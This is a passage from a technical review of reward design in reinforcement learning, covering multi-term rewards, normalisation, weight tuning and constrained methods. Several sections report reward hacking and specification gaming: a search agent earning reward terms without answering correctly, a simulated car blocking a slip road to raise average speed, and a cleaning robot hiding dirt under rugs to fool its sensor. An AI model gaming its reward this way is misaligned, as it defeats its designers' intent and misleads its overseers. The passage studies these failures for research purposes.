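per step, where a small ε makes visits to the goal rare. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.97. Now suppose the proxy pays 1.1 for the intermediate state instead of −1, a change of about 2% of the goal reward. Staying in the intermediate state forever then earns 1.1 per step, more than the 0.99 from visiting the goal, and the true average drops to −1. Motif's division by N³ guards against this failure, because no message can keep paying indefinitely.

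### Two rewards with a joint peak

Language-model training often combines several reward models, which are automatic scores that each measure one quality of a text. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) lists weighted sums with fixed or learned weights among the current methods, along with constraints and separate normalisation. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) examined how far such rewards can rise before further increases stop improving the text.

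They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply. The other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. Human ratings would have been expensive, so they used an average of other automatic measures of text quality and variety as the true objective.

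Training on either reward alone, without the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, raised quality at first and then lowered it, so neither term worked alone if training went on long enough. The paper calls the reward score at which quality peaks the "proxy point".

To find the best pair of scores, they plotted quality against both rewards, using the same runs, and fitted a surface. The surface peaked at a different pair of scores from the two separate proxy points. An invented formula shows how this can happen. Suppose quality is

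$$Q = 2x + 2y - x^2 - y^2 - xy$$

where x and y are the two scores, and the last term means that raising both does some of the same damage twice. With y at 0, quality peaks at x = 1, and the reverse holds for y. But raising both to 1 gives a quality of only 1, no better than raising one of them. The joint peak is at x = y = 2/3, where quality is 1.33. A designer who tuned each reward separately would therefore push both too far.

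Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the shift to correlation between the rewards. This is plausible but not well tested, since they studied a single pair and did not vary how strongly the two were correlated. They also predicted the joint peak from the fitted surface, and no run had reached it. However, aiming for the joint peak later gave better text than aiming for the separate peaks, so the shift mattered in practice for this pair.

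### Aiming for a score instead of maximising it

A fixed weighted sum keeps rewarding a higher METEOR score after it has stopped being useful. The constrained method of Moskovitz and colleagues gives each reward a target instead:

$$\max_\pi\; -\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_i(\pi) = \theta_i \ \text{ for each reward } i$$

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model π has moved from the original model π₀. Training minimizes this divergence while bringing each return J to its target θ, which is its value at the joint peak. It also adjusts the weight of each reward, as EIPO adjusts its Lagrange multiplier. Unlike in EIPO, a weight can become negative if its reward stays above the target, and further increases in that reward then reduce the total.

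Across five runs, this method produced the best text by the end of training, slightly ahead of a version that treated the targets as minimums. That version let the intent score drift past its peak, which may explain the difference. A third version maximised the weighted sum while keeping each reward below its target. It did worse, probably because training was less stable.

Moskovitz and colleagues were fairly careful in comparing the constrained method with ordinary weighted sums. They used ten preliminary runs to choose the fixed weights and ten to find the targets. When they trained three times as long, the constrained method was more stable than the fixed weights, which they had tuned for the shorter duration. Targets 10% too low or too high gave worse results, so the method depends on locating the peak fairly accurately.

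Finding the targets requires some access to the true objective. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find them within a single training run by checking quality at intervals and adjusting the targets with a simple search. This saved a lot of computation, though the search sometimes settled on a local peak. They used only two rewards, and the range of achievable targets was small, so the search may be harder with many rewards.

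The evidence is sound for this setting but narrow, because it comes from one small model and one dataset and relies on automatic measures instead of human judgement. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the constrained method to a reward model based on a language model, but it used only one reward, so it doesn't test balancing several.

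### Correctness as one term of five

A more recent example comes from an engineer's account of training a model with 4 billion parameters to answer questions by searching for information. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a reward with five terms:

$$r = F_1 + w_g\,\text{grounding} - w_c\,\text{cost} - w_r\,\text{redundancy} - w_a\,\text{invalid actions}$$

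F₁ measures the overlap between the answer and the reference, from 0 to 1. The grounding term rewards answers whose words appear in the retrieved text. The other terms penalise searching, repeated queries and malformed commands.

By about step 1,000 of training, the reward had risen to around 0.50, but the share of held-out questions answered exactly right had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed around step 1,302. Verma suspected that the maximum length was cutting answers off and doubled it, but training collapsed again.

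Verma attributes the failure to the other four terms, which the agent could earn without answering correctly. That alone doesn't make wrong answers optimal, because a correct answer with the same search behaviour would still earn more. The agent may have learned the easier terms first and neglected the hard one, as Liu and colleagues' models did with answer length. If so, this was a learner failure.

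The cost term could also have changed the best policy. If each search has a penalty of 0.05, then, leaving the other terms aside, the agent earns more reward by skipping any search that would raise the expected F₁ by less than 0.05. Verma's table shows the agent making about one query per question by step 1,000, which fits this explanation. But the accompanying text describes an agent that learned to search a lot, which would point to a different fault.

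Verma then multiplied the four behaviour terms by a gate that depends on correctness:

$$r = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,\big(w_g\,\text{grounding} - w_c\,\text{cost} - w_r\,\text{redundancy} - w_a\,\text{invalid actions}\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, so the gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer and 0.73 for a perfect one. A wrong answer no longer earns anything for being grounded, but it also loses nothing for wasteful searching, because the gate removes the penalties too. A perfect answer would score below a completely wrong one if its penalties exceeded its grounding reward by more than 1.37.

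In Verma's comparison, the gated reward outperformed the plain sum. Training on F₁ alone did worse than either. The agent searched excessively, and Verma stopped the run around step 600 after training collapsed. So the extra terms seem to have kept training from collapsing, even while they drew the agent away from correct answers.

Verma argues that changing the weights could only move the problem elsewhere, but none of the four completed ablations retuned the plain sum's weights. The data are also weak, since Verma reports no repeat runs for these comparisons and some of the other ablations crashed or remain unfinished. Two evaluations of the best model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma does not resolve the discrepancy. This 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point drop offered as evidence of reward hacking.

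### Normalising each term before adding

Controlled experiments give better evidence on one possible cause, the way training rescales a sum. Liu and colleagues trained models to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a reward of 0 or 1 for using the required format. These are averages over five runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training method | Accuracy | Correct format |
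|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| Add rewards, then normalise the total (GRPO) | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Add rewards, subtract the group's mean only | 29.3% | 0% |
| Normalise each reward, then add | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Normalising a reward subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Doing this separately for each reward improved both accuracy and format. The gains were smaller on a model twice the size, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for format.

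When the division by the standard deviation was skipped entirely, the model lost the required format. This is probably because correctness can vary by 6 points within a group, while format can vary by only 1. The division enlarges the learning signal in groups where only the format differs. Without it, groups with large differences in correctness dominate training.

At equal weights, a reward with a standard deviation of 3 within a group has ten times the influence of one with a standard deviation of 0.3. *Two is better than one* (2026) tested this by changing the normalisation while keeping the prompts, random seeds and other settings fixed. The model was trained on one reward for format and agreement among answers, and another for its own certainty. Accuracy on mathematics problems stayed at its peak with separate normalisation, but peaked early and then drifted down when the rewards were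 added without it.

Separate normalisation also changes the training objective. If one of 16 answers breaks the format, its format score is 3.9 standard deviations below the average. If half of them break it, each is only one standard deviation below, so a rare failure counts almost four times as much as a common one. The improvement may come partly from this change in weighting, and not only from preserving information that the sum discards.

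Separate normalisation doesn't remove trade-offs between the terms. In a coding experiment, Liu and colleagues started with rewards for passing tests and for short, correct answers, then added a third for code that runs without errors. With separate normalisation, the third reward reduced the error rate on all four test sets, in one case from 13.2% to 2.5%. But the average share of tests passed also fell on all four, by between 0.2 and 3.3 percentage points. With ordinary GRPO, the share passed rose on three of the four. Most of these changes are small enough that they could be noise.

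Verma tried four variants of separate normalisation on the search agent's five terms, and none beat the gated sum. According to Verma, the separate signals partly cancelled because the terms were correlated, as thorough searching improves answers but also raises cost. The plain sum contains the same conflict, though separate normalisation could make it worse by enlarging a small cost penalty. The results are weak evidence against the method because one variant was unstable and crashed, and another ran out of memory around step 213.

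In image generation, two reward terms worked better together than alone. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trained an image model on a human preference score and a checklist of whether the image matched its description. Training on preference alone lowered the checklist score by 1.1%, and training on the checklist alone lowered the preference score by 2.5%. Training on both, with each normalised separately, raised both scores, and raised the checklist score more than the same number of steps on the checklist alone.

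## How much do the weights and the agent's capability matter?

In sweeps of reward weights, the agent often behaves almost the same across wide ranges but fails suddenly outside them. Designers regularly choose weights outside the safe range without noticing. A more capable agent can make this mistake worse or make it harmless.

### Weight sweeps

Khandelwal and Gupta (2026), in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, describe more than 70 training runs for a four-legged robot that follows velocity commands over rough ground. A person set the broad direction, and Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, chose and launched most of the runs in fourteen rounds. The later rounds mainly changed weights:

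| Round | Main change | Best velocity error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Moderate penalties, stronger gait and tracking rewards | 0.29 |
| 9 | Tracking weights of 7 and 3.5 | 0.27 |
| 10 | Gait weight of 0.5, or a body-height penalty of 10 | 0.271 |
| 11 | Both of these, with a tilt penalty of 10 | 0.266 |
| 12 | Penalty for uneven foot timing up from 4 to 6 | 0.263 |
| 13 | Tracking weights of 8 and 4, among other changes | no improvement |

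Retuning lowered the error by less than 3% between rounds 9 and 12. The improvement from round 8 to round 9 may partly reflect longer training. But in round 7, when Claude added new gait terms and set some penalties too high, the robot's body hit the ground in every episode of the worst runs.

Claude chose each round after seeing the last and often changed several weights at once, so the runs were not a controlled sweep. They still show why total reward is a poor guide to choosing weights. One early run reached a reward of about 68 and the best run of round 8 reached 116, yet both had a velocity error just under 0.3. Most of the difference in reward probably came from the larger weights on the gait and tracking rewards.

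In the simulated arm tasks of *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, leaving out a term hurt performance more than most changes of weight. To press the correct button out of four, the agent needed both a success bonus and a distance term that rewarded it for getting closer. When either was missing, it succeeded in fewer than 25% of trials. Raising the weight of the bonus didn't help an agent that had no distance term.

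The formula of a term mattered too. A penalty on plain distance gave at least 96% success with all four effort penalties in the study, while an exponential version did worse with two of them. When the effort weight was too high, the arm failed in different ways depending on the effort formula. It never moved under one, rose but stayed straight under another, and bent but stopped below the button under a third.

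### Weights that nobody wrote down

The balance between terms depends on more than the weights in the reward table. Sabatini and colleagues, for example, train with soft actor-critic, which adds an entropy bonus to the reward. If the weight of that bonus is fixed, multiplying the listed weights by ten makes the bonus a tenth as important relative to tracking. Versions of the algorithm that adjust the entropy weight automatically can undo much of this change.

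Many training programs also divide the reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation. Suppose a robot's ordinary reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, and a fall brings −200. While the robot falls on 2% of its steps, the standard deviation of the total reward is about 28, so a tracking improvement worth 0.1 shrinks to 0.004. When it later falls on only 1 in 10,000 steps, the standard deviation is about 2, and the same improvement is worth 0.05. The ratio between the tracking and fall terms stays the same, but both become about 14 times larger relative to any term that the program adds after the division, such as an entropy bonus.

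Subtracting the average reward is riskier than dividing. If a robot averages 1.5 per step, subtracting 1.5 from each step is the same as adding an alive bonus of −1.5. A robot that walks worse than average can then raise its return by falling over and ending the episode early. A normaliser for tasks that can end early should therefore only divide.

The control frequency also matters. *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) trains simulated one-legged and two-legged robots with a reward meant to keep its terms in the same balance when the frequency changes. Each control step earns 1 for staying up and at most 1 for moving at the target speed. The torque penalty is averaged over the simulator's shorter steps, so a longer control step doesn't bring a larger penalty.

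Averaging doesn't correct the discount factor, though. At γ = 0.99, the agent's horizon is roughly 100 steps, which is one second at 100 decisions per second but ten seconds at 10 decisions per second. If a designer slows the controller this much without changing γ, the agent loses ten times as many seconds of future reward when it falls.

### A hungry and thirsty agent

Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), measured how well rewards that suit one training setup work in another. Their task is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. It becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 per step. The true objective is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

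The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that stores its value estimates in a table, and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the true objective. They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

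| Settings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

The learning rate does not affect which policy is best under a reward, so the low correlation in the last row must come from learning, including random differences between runs. Much of the effect of the discount factor may also come from learning. For example, one reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. The agent avoided hunger on about 47 steps per episode at γ = 0.8, but on about 6 at γ = 0.99. This reward favours the right state at both settings, so the agent seems to have failed at 0.99 because it did not learn well. Chance probably exaggerates the general result, because each average covers only ten runs and many of the 5,196 rewards may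 be nearly equal in quality.

Booth and colleagues also gave the task to 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, 17 of them PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The researchers then computed the best policy for each final reward, which tests for optimum failure. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards favoured the right behaviour. Only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners, so 53% of the experts had submitted a reward that was wrong for some layouts.

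One participant's reward shows how a change of map can break a set of weights. It gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for having only one of the two needs, and 1 for having neither. Waiting by the water earns about 0.5 per step. Eating earns 0.5 more and lasts about ten steps before thirst returns, so reaching the food in time gains about 5. But each step of walking back thirsty loses 0.55. By a rough calculation without discounting:

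| Distance from water to food | Chance of arriving before thirst | Expected gain | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 73% | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 9 steps | 39% | 1.9 | 3.4 |

At the larger distance, the best policy stays at the water and never eats. This is the same mistake as giving a robot too much reward for standing. The participant could not have seen the mistake on an easy layout.

Most of the experts (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each state was on its own. Only 30% mentioned that the agent adds up rewards over time. Nearly all (97%) also rewarded things other than the true objective, although every available algorithm could learn from the true objective alone.

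Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 experts, or 68%, overfitted their reward to an algorithm. They counted a reward as overfitted if, with at least one of three standard algorithms, an earlier reward by the same person led to 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes. That is an average of only 4 more steps per 200-step episode. Some gaps were much larger. With one algorithm, an agent trained on a participant's discarded reward avoided hunger on about 28 steps per episode, compared with 0.2 for the participant's final choice.

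### Eight weights for a lunar lander

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners tune a harder reward. In *Lunar Lander*, a craft has to touch down between two flags, and the reward is a weighted sum of eight terms. The participants watched 15 pairs of landings, saw which landing in each pair an expert preferred, and adjusted the weights until the preferred landings earned higher returns. They didn't train agents while tuning.

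In a study by Muslimani and colleagues, five participants saw only the returns, while six others saw the returns and a score between −1 and 1 for how well their weights agreed with the expert overall. Agents later trained on the first group's final weights landed on the pad in 20% of attempts, compared with 63% for the second group's.

With five people in the first group, a mean of 20% and a standard error of 20 percentage points are possible only if roughly one set of weights nearly always worked and the other four nearly never did. All five people used the same terms and had made about 50 adjustments on average, so at least in this task, success depended almost entirely on the weights. The difference between the groups is less certain because it is based on so few people.

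### What crash risk does a driving reward accept?

The audit of self-driving rewards by Knox and colleagues shows how large a weight can need to be. Their indifference point, the chance of success at which driving and staying parked have equal value, converts into a distance:

$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{length of a trip}$$

The fraction is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 accounts for the crash happening halfway through a trip. Suppose a reward gives 100 for a completed trip of 10 km, 0 for staying parked and −200 in total for a trip that ends in a crash. Two successful trips then offset one crash, so p is two thirds, and a car that crashes every 25 km scores as well as one that stays parked. To raise that break-even distance to 100,000 km, the crash would have to score about −1,000,000, which is 10,000 times the size of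 the reward for a trip.

An agent early in training might respond to such a penalty by not driving, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a smaller penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent's driving improves.

The calculation by Knox and colleagues ignores discounting, although nearly all the papers they reviewed trained with it. At γ = 0.99, a crash 500 steps ahead counts for 0.7% of its full weight in the decision to set off. Readers often could not have calculated this effect, because only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode.

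The papers also rarely make it possible to tell whether poor results came from the reward or the learner. In eight of the ten, the reward clearly included rules of thumb as well as outcomes, and only three of those eight reported the return their cars earned. One of the eight did trace a fault to its reward, where racing cars took poor lines partly because they earned reward for staying in the middle of the track.

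### Language models as reward designers

Language models now do some of this tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes a reward as program code, trains agents on it and revises it based on the results. In one round on a button-pressing task, eight rewards written by the same model produced agents with success rates between 0% and 89%. Further rounds bring diminishing returns. According to the paper, this is likely because most of the rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients.

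Better scores also didn't reliably mean better behaviour. Two of the paper's authors rated videos of simulated humanoids from a standard benchmark. Nine of the 67 trained policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Hand-written programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much. In a simulated caregiving task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

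The hand-written programs show that training alone doesn't explain the strange gaits. They don't prove an optimum failure, because a natural gait might score higher still. But if hopping and walking earn the same on every term, no choice of weights can make one score higher than the other, and the designer has to add or change a term.

### Stronger agents under a flawed reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of whether stronger agents do more damage under the same flawed reward. They used four simulated environments: road traffic, social distancing during an epidemic, insulin dosing for diabetes, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. For these they wrote nine proxies of three kinds:

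| Kind of error | Meaning | Proxies | True return fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The right terms with the wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological | A different measure of the same goal | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | A measure that covers only part of the system | 1 | 1 | 1 |

They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agent's neural networks, over a range of two to four orders of magnitude. As a check, they also varied training length, action precision and observation quality.

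In one of the abrupt cases, a self-driving car has to join a motorway from a slip road. The objective includes short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. With small networks, the car merged and slowed the other cars slightly. With networks above a certain size, it stopped on the slip road, so the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to brake. Average speed rose, but so did the average commute time, because the stopped car never arrived. The small networks had behaved well only because they failed to find the policy with the higher proxy reward, much like the NetHack agent that was too weak to exploit the faulty oracle detector.

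Misweighting is the kind of error closest to a badly balanced sum of tracking and viability terms, and its results are milder. Penalising lane changes too little led to an abrupt drop in true return as networks grew, but penalising acceleration, health costs or jerky movement too little did not, according to the paper's summary of its results.

Other results in the same paper weaken that reassurance. In *Riverraid*, the true reward combined staying alive with moving smoothly, much as a robot's reward does, and the proxy gave smoothness too little weight. With longer training, the true return first rose with the proxy and then fell. The paper also lists a misweighted proxy for the merging task, apparently the one on acceleration. One of the authors labelled 7 of 10 policies under that proxy problematic. Policies were labelled relative to each other, so the labels don't establish a decline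 with network size. Still, only the epidemic case shows no sign of trouble.

Each proxy had one fixed error, so the experiments don't show how wrong a weight has to be before capability matters. The epidemic environment gives a hint, because setting the weight on health too low did no visible harm, but leaving out political cost did, and leaving a term out of a weighted sum is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

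More precise actions in the traffic check and better testing in the epidemic check lowered the true return while the proxy return stayed about the same, so harder optimisation of the proxy does not explain these drops. The stronger agents apparently switched between policies with nearly the same proxy return. Checking the correlation between proxy and true reward would not have given a warning either, since it was positive in most cases, including some where the true return fell.

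### When capability helps

More capability can also improve behaviour. Pan and colleagues rewarded a *Riverraid* agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the ordinary game score as the true return. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, although some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start.

Khandelwal and Gupta saw a similar benefit from a better learner. They trained their robot with PPO and with HIM, their adaptation of a published method, on the same terrain and with the same reward. Both robots survived most episodes, but the PPO robot walked and earned more than 60, while the HIM robot stood still and earned less than 10. Standing still was therefore a failure of the learner, which stronger optimisation fixed. The comparison is weak evidence about HIM in general, because it tests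 only one adaptation, which may contain errors.

Capability can also change the weights at which the best policy switches. The invented robot's WALK policy falls on 2% of steps, and without a novelty term it beats STAND only up to a survival weight of 0.43. If a better controller cuts the fall rate to 0.5%, WALK's tracking return doubles to 60.2 and its survival return rises to 66.9. This raises the limit on the survival weight about fourfold, to 1.76. With a novelty term, the effect could be in either direction, because a more capable robot could also find higher-scoring ways to wander.

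More recent work extends the pessimistic argument without repeating the experiment. Wang and colleagues argue that stronger optimisation amplifies the errors of any simplified reward, but their survey concerns language and multimodal models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* hypothesises that better automated designers will widen the gap between score and natural behaviour.

Neither these papers nor Pan and colleagues' study of nine proxies tests exploration, tracking and viability terms together. An experiment to do so would train agents of several sizes on a grid of weights for all three terms, in a task small enough to compute the best policy for each setting. If larger agents did worse only where the best policy was wrong, the weights would be the cause. If small agents also failed where the best policy was right, the experiment would show what share of the safe weight settings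 a weak learner fails on.

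## What can replace or repair a fixed weighted sum?

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces a weight with a limit, such as how often the robot is allowed to fall. A designer may be able to set this limit without knowing how much tracking one fall is worth. Other repairs combine the terms with a different formula, keep them separate, or change the weights during training.

### A floor on survival

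For the walking robot, with no novelty term, the designer could ask for the best tracking that keeps the expected survival return at 50 or more:

$$\max_\pi\; J_T(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_V(\pi) \ge 50$$

A common way to solve such problems, which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes in general form, is to move the limit into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ:

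$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_T(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(J_V(\pi) - 50\big)$$

The multiplier is a self-adjusting weight on survival that rises while the robot is below the survival floor and falls while the robot is above it. Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization uses the same kind of multiplier to protect the task return from an exploration bonus, and Moskovitz and colleagues use it to hold reward model scores at their targets.

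With λ at zero, the best policy is WALK, whose survival return of 33.6 is 16.4 short of the floor. The multiplier λ therefore rises until it passes 0.427, where STAND becomes the best policy. STAND exceeds the floor by 50, so λ then falls, about three times as fast as it rose. If the robot always switched to the best policy immediately, it would spend about three quarters of its training walking and one quarter standing still.

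Those proportions are also the exact solution. If the robot stands still in about 25% of runs and walks in the rest, its expected survival return is 50 and its expected tracking return is 23.2, the highest any mixture of its gaits can reach while meeting this floor. Like the earlier coin toss between the two gaits, this mixture meets the constraint only on average, which is probably not what the designer wanted.

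The careful gait also meets the required minimum, and every robot that used it would walk. But no value of λ selects it, because λ is just another weight in the sum. To get this gait, the designer would have to rule out random mixtures and use a search method that doesn't rely on a weighted sum.

The step size, which sets how fast λ changes, also matters. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) reports results for several step sizes with agents that had to solve a task without breaking safety rules. At one cost limit, the average return over three runs was 0.607 with a step size of 0.01, 0.405 with 0.02, 0.203 with 0.05 and zero with 0.15. The averages at 0.02 and 0.05 are almost exactly two thirds and one third of the average at 0.01, probably because one of the three runs failed completely at 0.02 and two did at 0.05. If so, a poor step size made total failure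 more likely rather than making every agent slightly worse.

### Constrained training of legged robots

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained seven simulated legged robots weighing between 11 and 135 kg. Six had four legs, and the seventh was the humanoid Atlas. The reward had only three terms, for tracking, joint torque and smooth actions. Eleven constraints handled the rest, including these:

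| Constraint | Limit | Result across the seven robots |
|---|---|---|
| Joints outside their allowed angles | 2.5% | 1.1% to 1.9% |
| Contact by any part except the feet | 2.5% | 0.2% to 0.8% |
| Body too low, too high or too tilted | 2.5% | 0.1% to 0.9% |
| Feet out of step with the planned gait | 25% | 12% to 17% |

Instead of a Lagrange multiplier, they used a logarithmic barrier. If each constraint k has an expected discounted cost J_k and a limit d_k, the objective is

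$$J(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_k \log\big(d_k - J_k(\pi)\big)$$

In this formula, the effective weight of each cost is 1/(t(d_k − J_k)), which grows as the cost approaches its limit. With t = 100 and a limit of 2.5, the weight is 0.007 at a cost of 1 and 0.2 at a cost of 2.45. A constraint that the robot meets by a wide margin therefore has almost no influence on training.

The logarithm is undefined above the limit, where an untrained robot usually starts. Kim and colleagues solve this by temporarily raising each limit to just above the current cost and lowering it as the robot improves. When they made this margin ten times larger, unwanted body motion ended at 0.44, above its limit of 0.35. Making the barrier ten times sharper had a similar effect.

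The gait constraint also discourages standing still. In a trot, each foot should be in the air half the time, so a robot that keeps all four feet on the ground is out of step half the time, which is twice the limit. It could satisfy the constraint by stepping on the spot, but the tracking term discourages that. This term penalises the squared speed error, so unlike the bell-shaped reward, it gives the strongest incentive to robots far from their target speed.

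During about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, the real four-legged robot Raibo stayed within the three joint constraints that its sensors could check. Kim and colleagues changed only one reward coefficient between robots, the one for torque, but they also adjusted several limits, such as foot height, and set the range of Atlas's hips by watching videos of the robot. Constraints therefore moved much of the tuning to quantities with physical units, where a designer can make a sensible first guess.

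These are constraints on averages too. A 2.5% limit on body contact allows every robot to touch the ground occasionally, but it also allows one robot in forty to lie on its belly all the time. The measured rates were low enough that this probably didn't happen, but a designer who cares about the worst run should check individual runs.

Evidence for humanoids is thinner, since Kim and colleagues tested Atlas only in simulation. *ECO* (2026) trains a humanoid under an energy limit and reports that setting limits was easier than tuning reward weights, but it had difficulty adding constraints on self-collision, foot speed and foot height. A humanoid has a much smaller area of support than a four-legged robot, so fewer movements satisfy all the requirements at once. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) still calls constrained training on humanoid hardware an open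 challenge.

A limit on how the robot behaves after training also doesn't protect it while it learns. According to *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), no constrained method yet guarantees that violations during training will be close to zero. This matters mainly when a real robot is being trained, rather than a simulated one. The paper's method adjusts the reward weights during training according to constraint thresholds, and its experiments include a four-legged robot learning in the real world.

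### Penalising a known exploit

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, studied a simulated cleaning robot in a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty squares and a bin. A sensor counts squares that don't look dirty, so the robot can raise the count as much by covering dirt with a rug as by vacuuming it up. The true reward is the number of units of dirt that reach the bin.

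An agent trained on the sensor reward covered two squares and delivered nothing. Osei then subtracted 2 from the reward each time the agent covered dirt, and 2 more if it ended the episode still carrying some. An agent trained on the revised reward covered nothing and delivered two of the four units.

Osei calls this constrained reinforcement learning, but the multiplier never changes, so the method is a weighted sum with a new penalty. It works because the penalty measures exactly what the sensor gets wrong. Every unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view ends up under a rug, in the bin or in the robot's hands, so

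$$\text{sensor gain} = \text{deliveries} + \text{violations}$$

Subtracting twice the violations leaves deliveries minus violations. Ignoring discounting, the new reward therefore favours honest cleaning. But writing this penalty requires Osei to know both exploits in advance and have a way to detect them.

Osei also proves that with a hard cap of K violations, the number of deliveries is at least the sensor gain minus K. This bound alone does not ensure any deliveries, because a robot that never touches dirt satisfies it with zero.

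The experiment doesn't show how much the penalty achieved alone, because the penalised agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. Both agents used a single room layout. Osei states that the final agent abandoned no dirt, but the reported violation count of 1, with no dirt covered, means it was still carrying a unit at the end. Osei's reported gains of 2 and 3 also conflict with the other figures, since both agents started with the same number of dirty squares and finished with a sensor count of 23.

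### Multiplying terms

A designer can stop good tracking from making up for bad posture by multiplying the terms:

$$r = u\,r_T$$

where u runs from 0 for a robot on the ground to 1 for a fully upright one. Suppose one gait tracks at 0.9 but scores only 0.2 for posture, and another scores 0.55 on both. Their sums are equal at 1.1, but their products are 0.18 and about 0.30, so multiplying favours the balanced gait. A robot on the ground earns nothing however well it matches its commanded speed.

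The invented robot is either upright or fallen, so u is 1 until it falls. Until then, the product equals the tracking reward, so WALK scores highest, as it does on tracking alone. Multiplying removes the incentive to stand still, but in this case it adds no caution beyond what tracking already requires.

Multiplying all three terms brings back an optimum failure. WALK earns 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 per step and WANDER earns 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. But WANDER falls less often, so its return is 8.0, compared with 6.0 for WALK. The product shouldn't include a term the designer doesn't value for its own sake.

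A product also gives an untrained robot very little to learn from. If it scores 0.02 for tracking and 0.2 for posture, doubling its tracking score raises a sum by 0.02 but the product by only 0.004. Products therefore suit a robot that can already do each part of the task a little.

Negative terms cause a different problem in *CaT* (2024), short for "constraints as terminations", a method for legged robots. CaT enforces constraints by ending episodes at random when the robot violates them, and a real four-legged Solo-12 learned to cross difficult terrain this way. If a violation ends the episode with probability δ, the agent in effect receives (1 − δ) times its reward. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that this factor also shrinks penalties. With a task reward of 1 and a power penalty of 3, the total is −2 without a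 violation and −1 with a violation at δ = 0.5, so the agent gets a higher reward by violating the constraint.

The lunar paper's solution is to make every term non-negative, for example by rewarding low power use instead of penalising high power use. This stops violations from shrinking a penalty, but it could make standing still attractive again, because a motionless robot uses little power and would collect that reward at every step, much like an alive bonus.

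### Priority orders and concave utilities

A priority order, also called a lexicographic order, puts one objective strictly first. If survival comes before tracking, policy π is better than π′ when

$$J_V(\pi) > J_V(\pi') \quad\text{or}\quad J_V(\pi) = J_V(\pi')\ \text{and}\ J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi')$$

For the invented robot, this order selects STAND, because no amount of tracking can make up for any loss of survival. A more useful version gives survival priority only up to a minimum level, and it becomes the constrained problem whenever the robot can reach that level.

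Vamplew and colleagues note that a single number can't represent a priority order in general. Each survival return would need its own interval of scores, running from poor tracking to good tracking. These intervals can't overlap, and the number line fits only as many non-overlapping intervals as there are whole numbers, which is too few for a continuous range of survival returns. This problem doesn't arise with finitely many policies. With any survival weight above 1.2, the weighted sum ranks STAND, WANDER and WALK in the same order as survival priority does.

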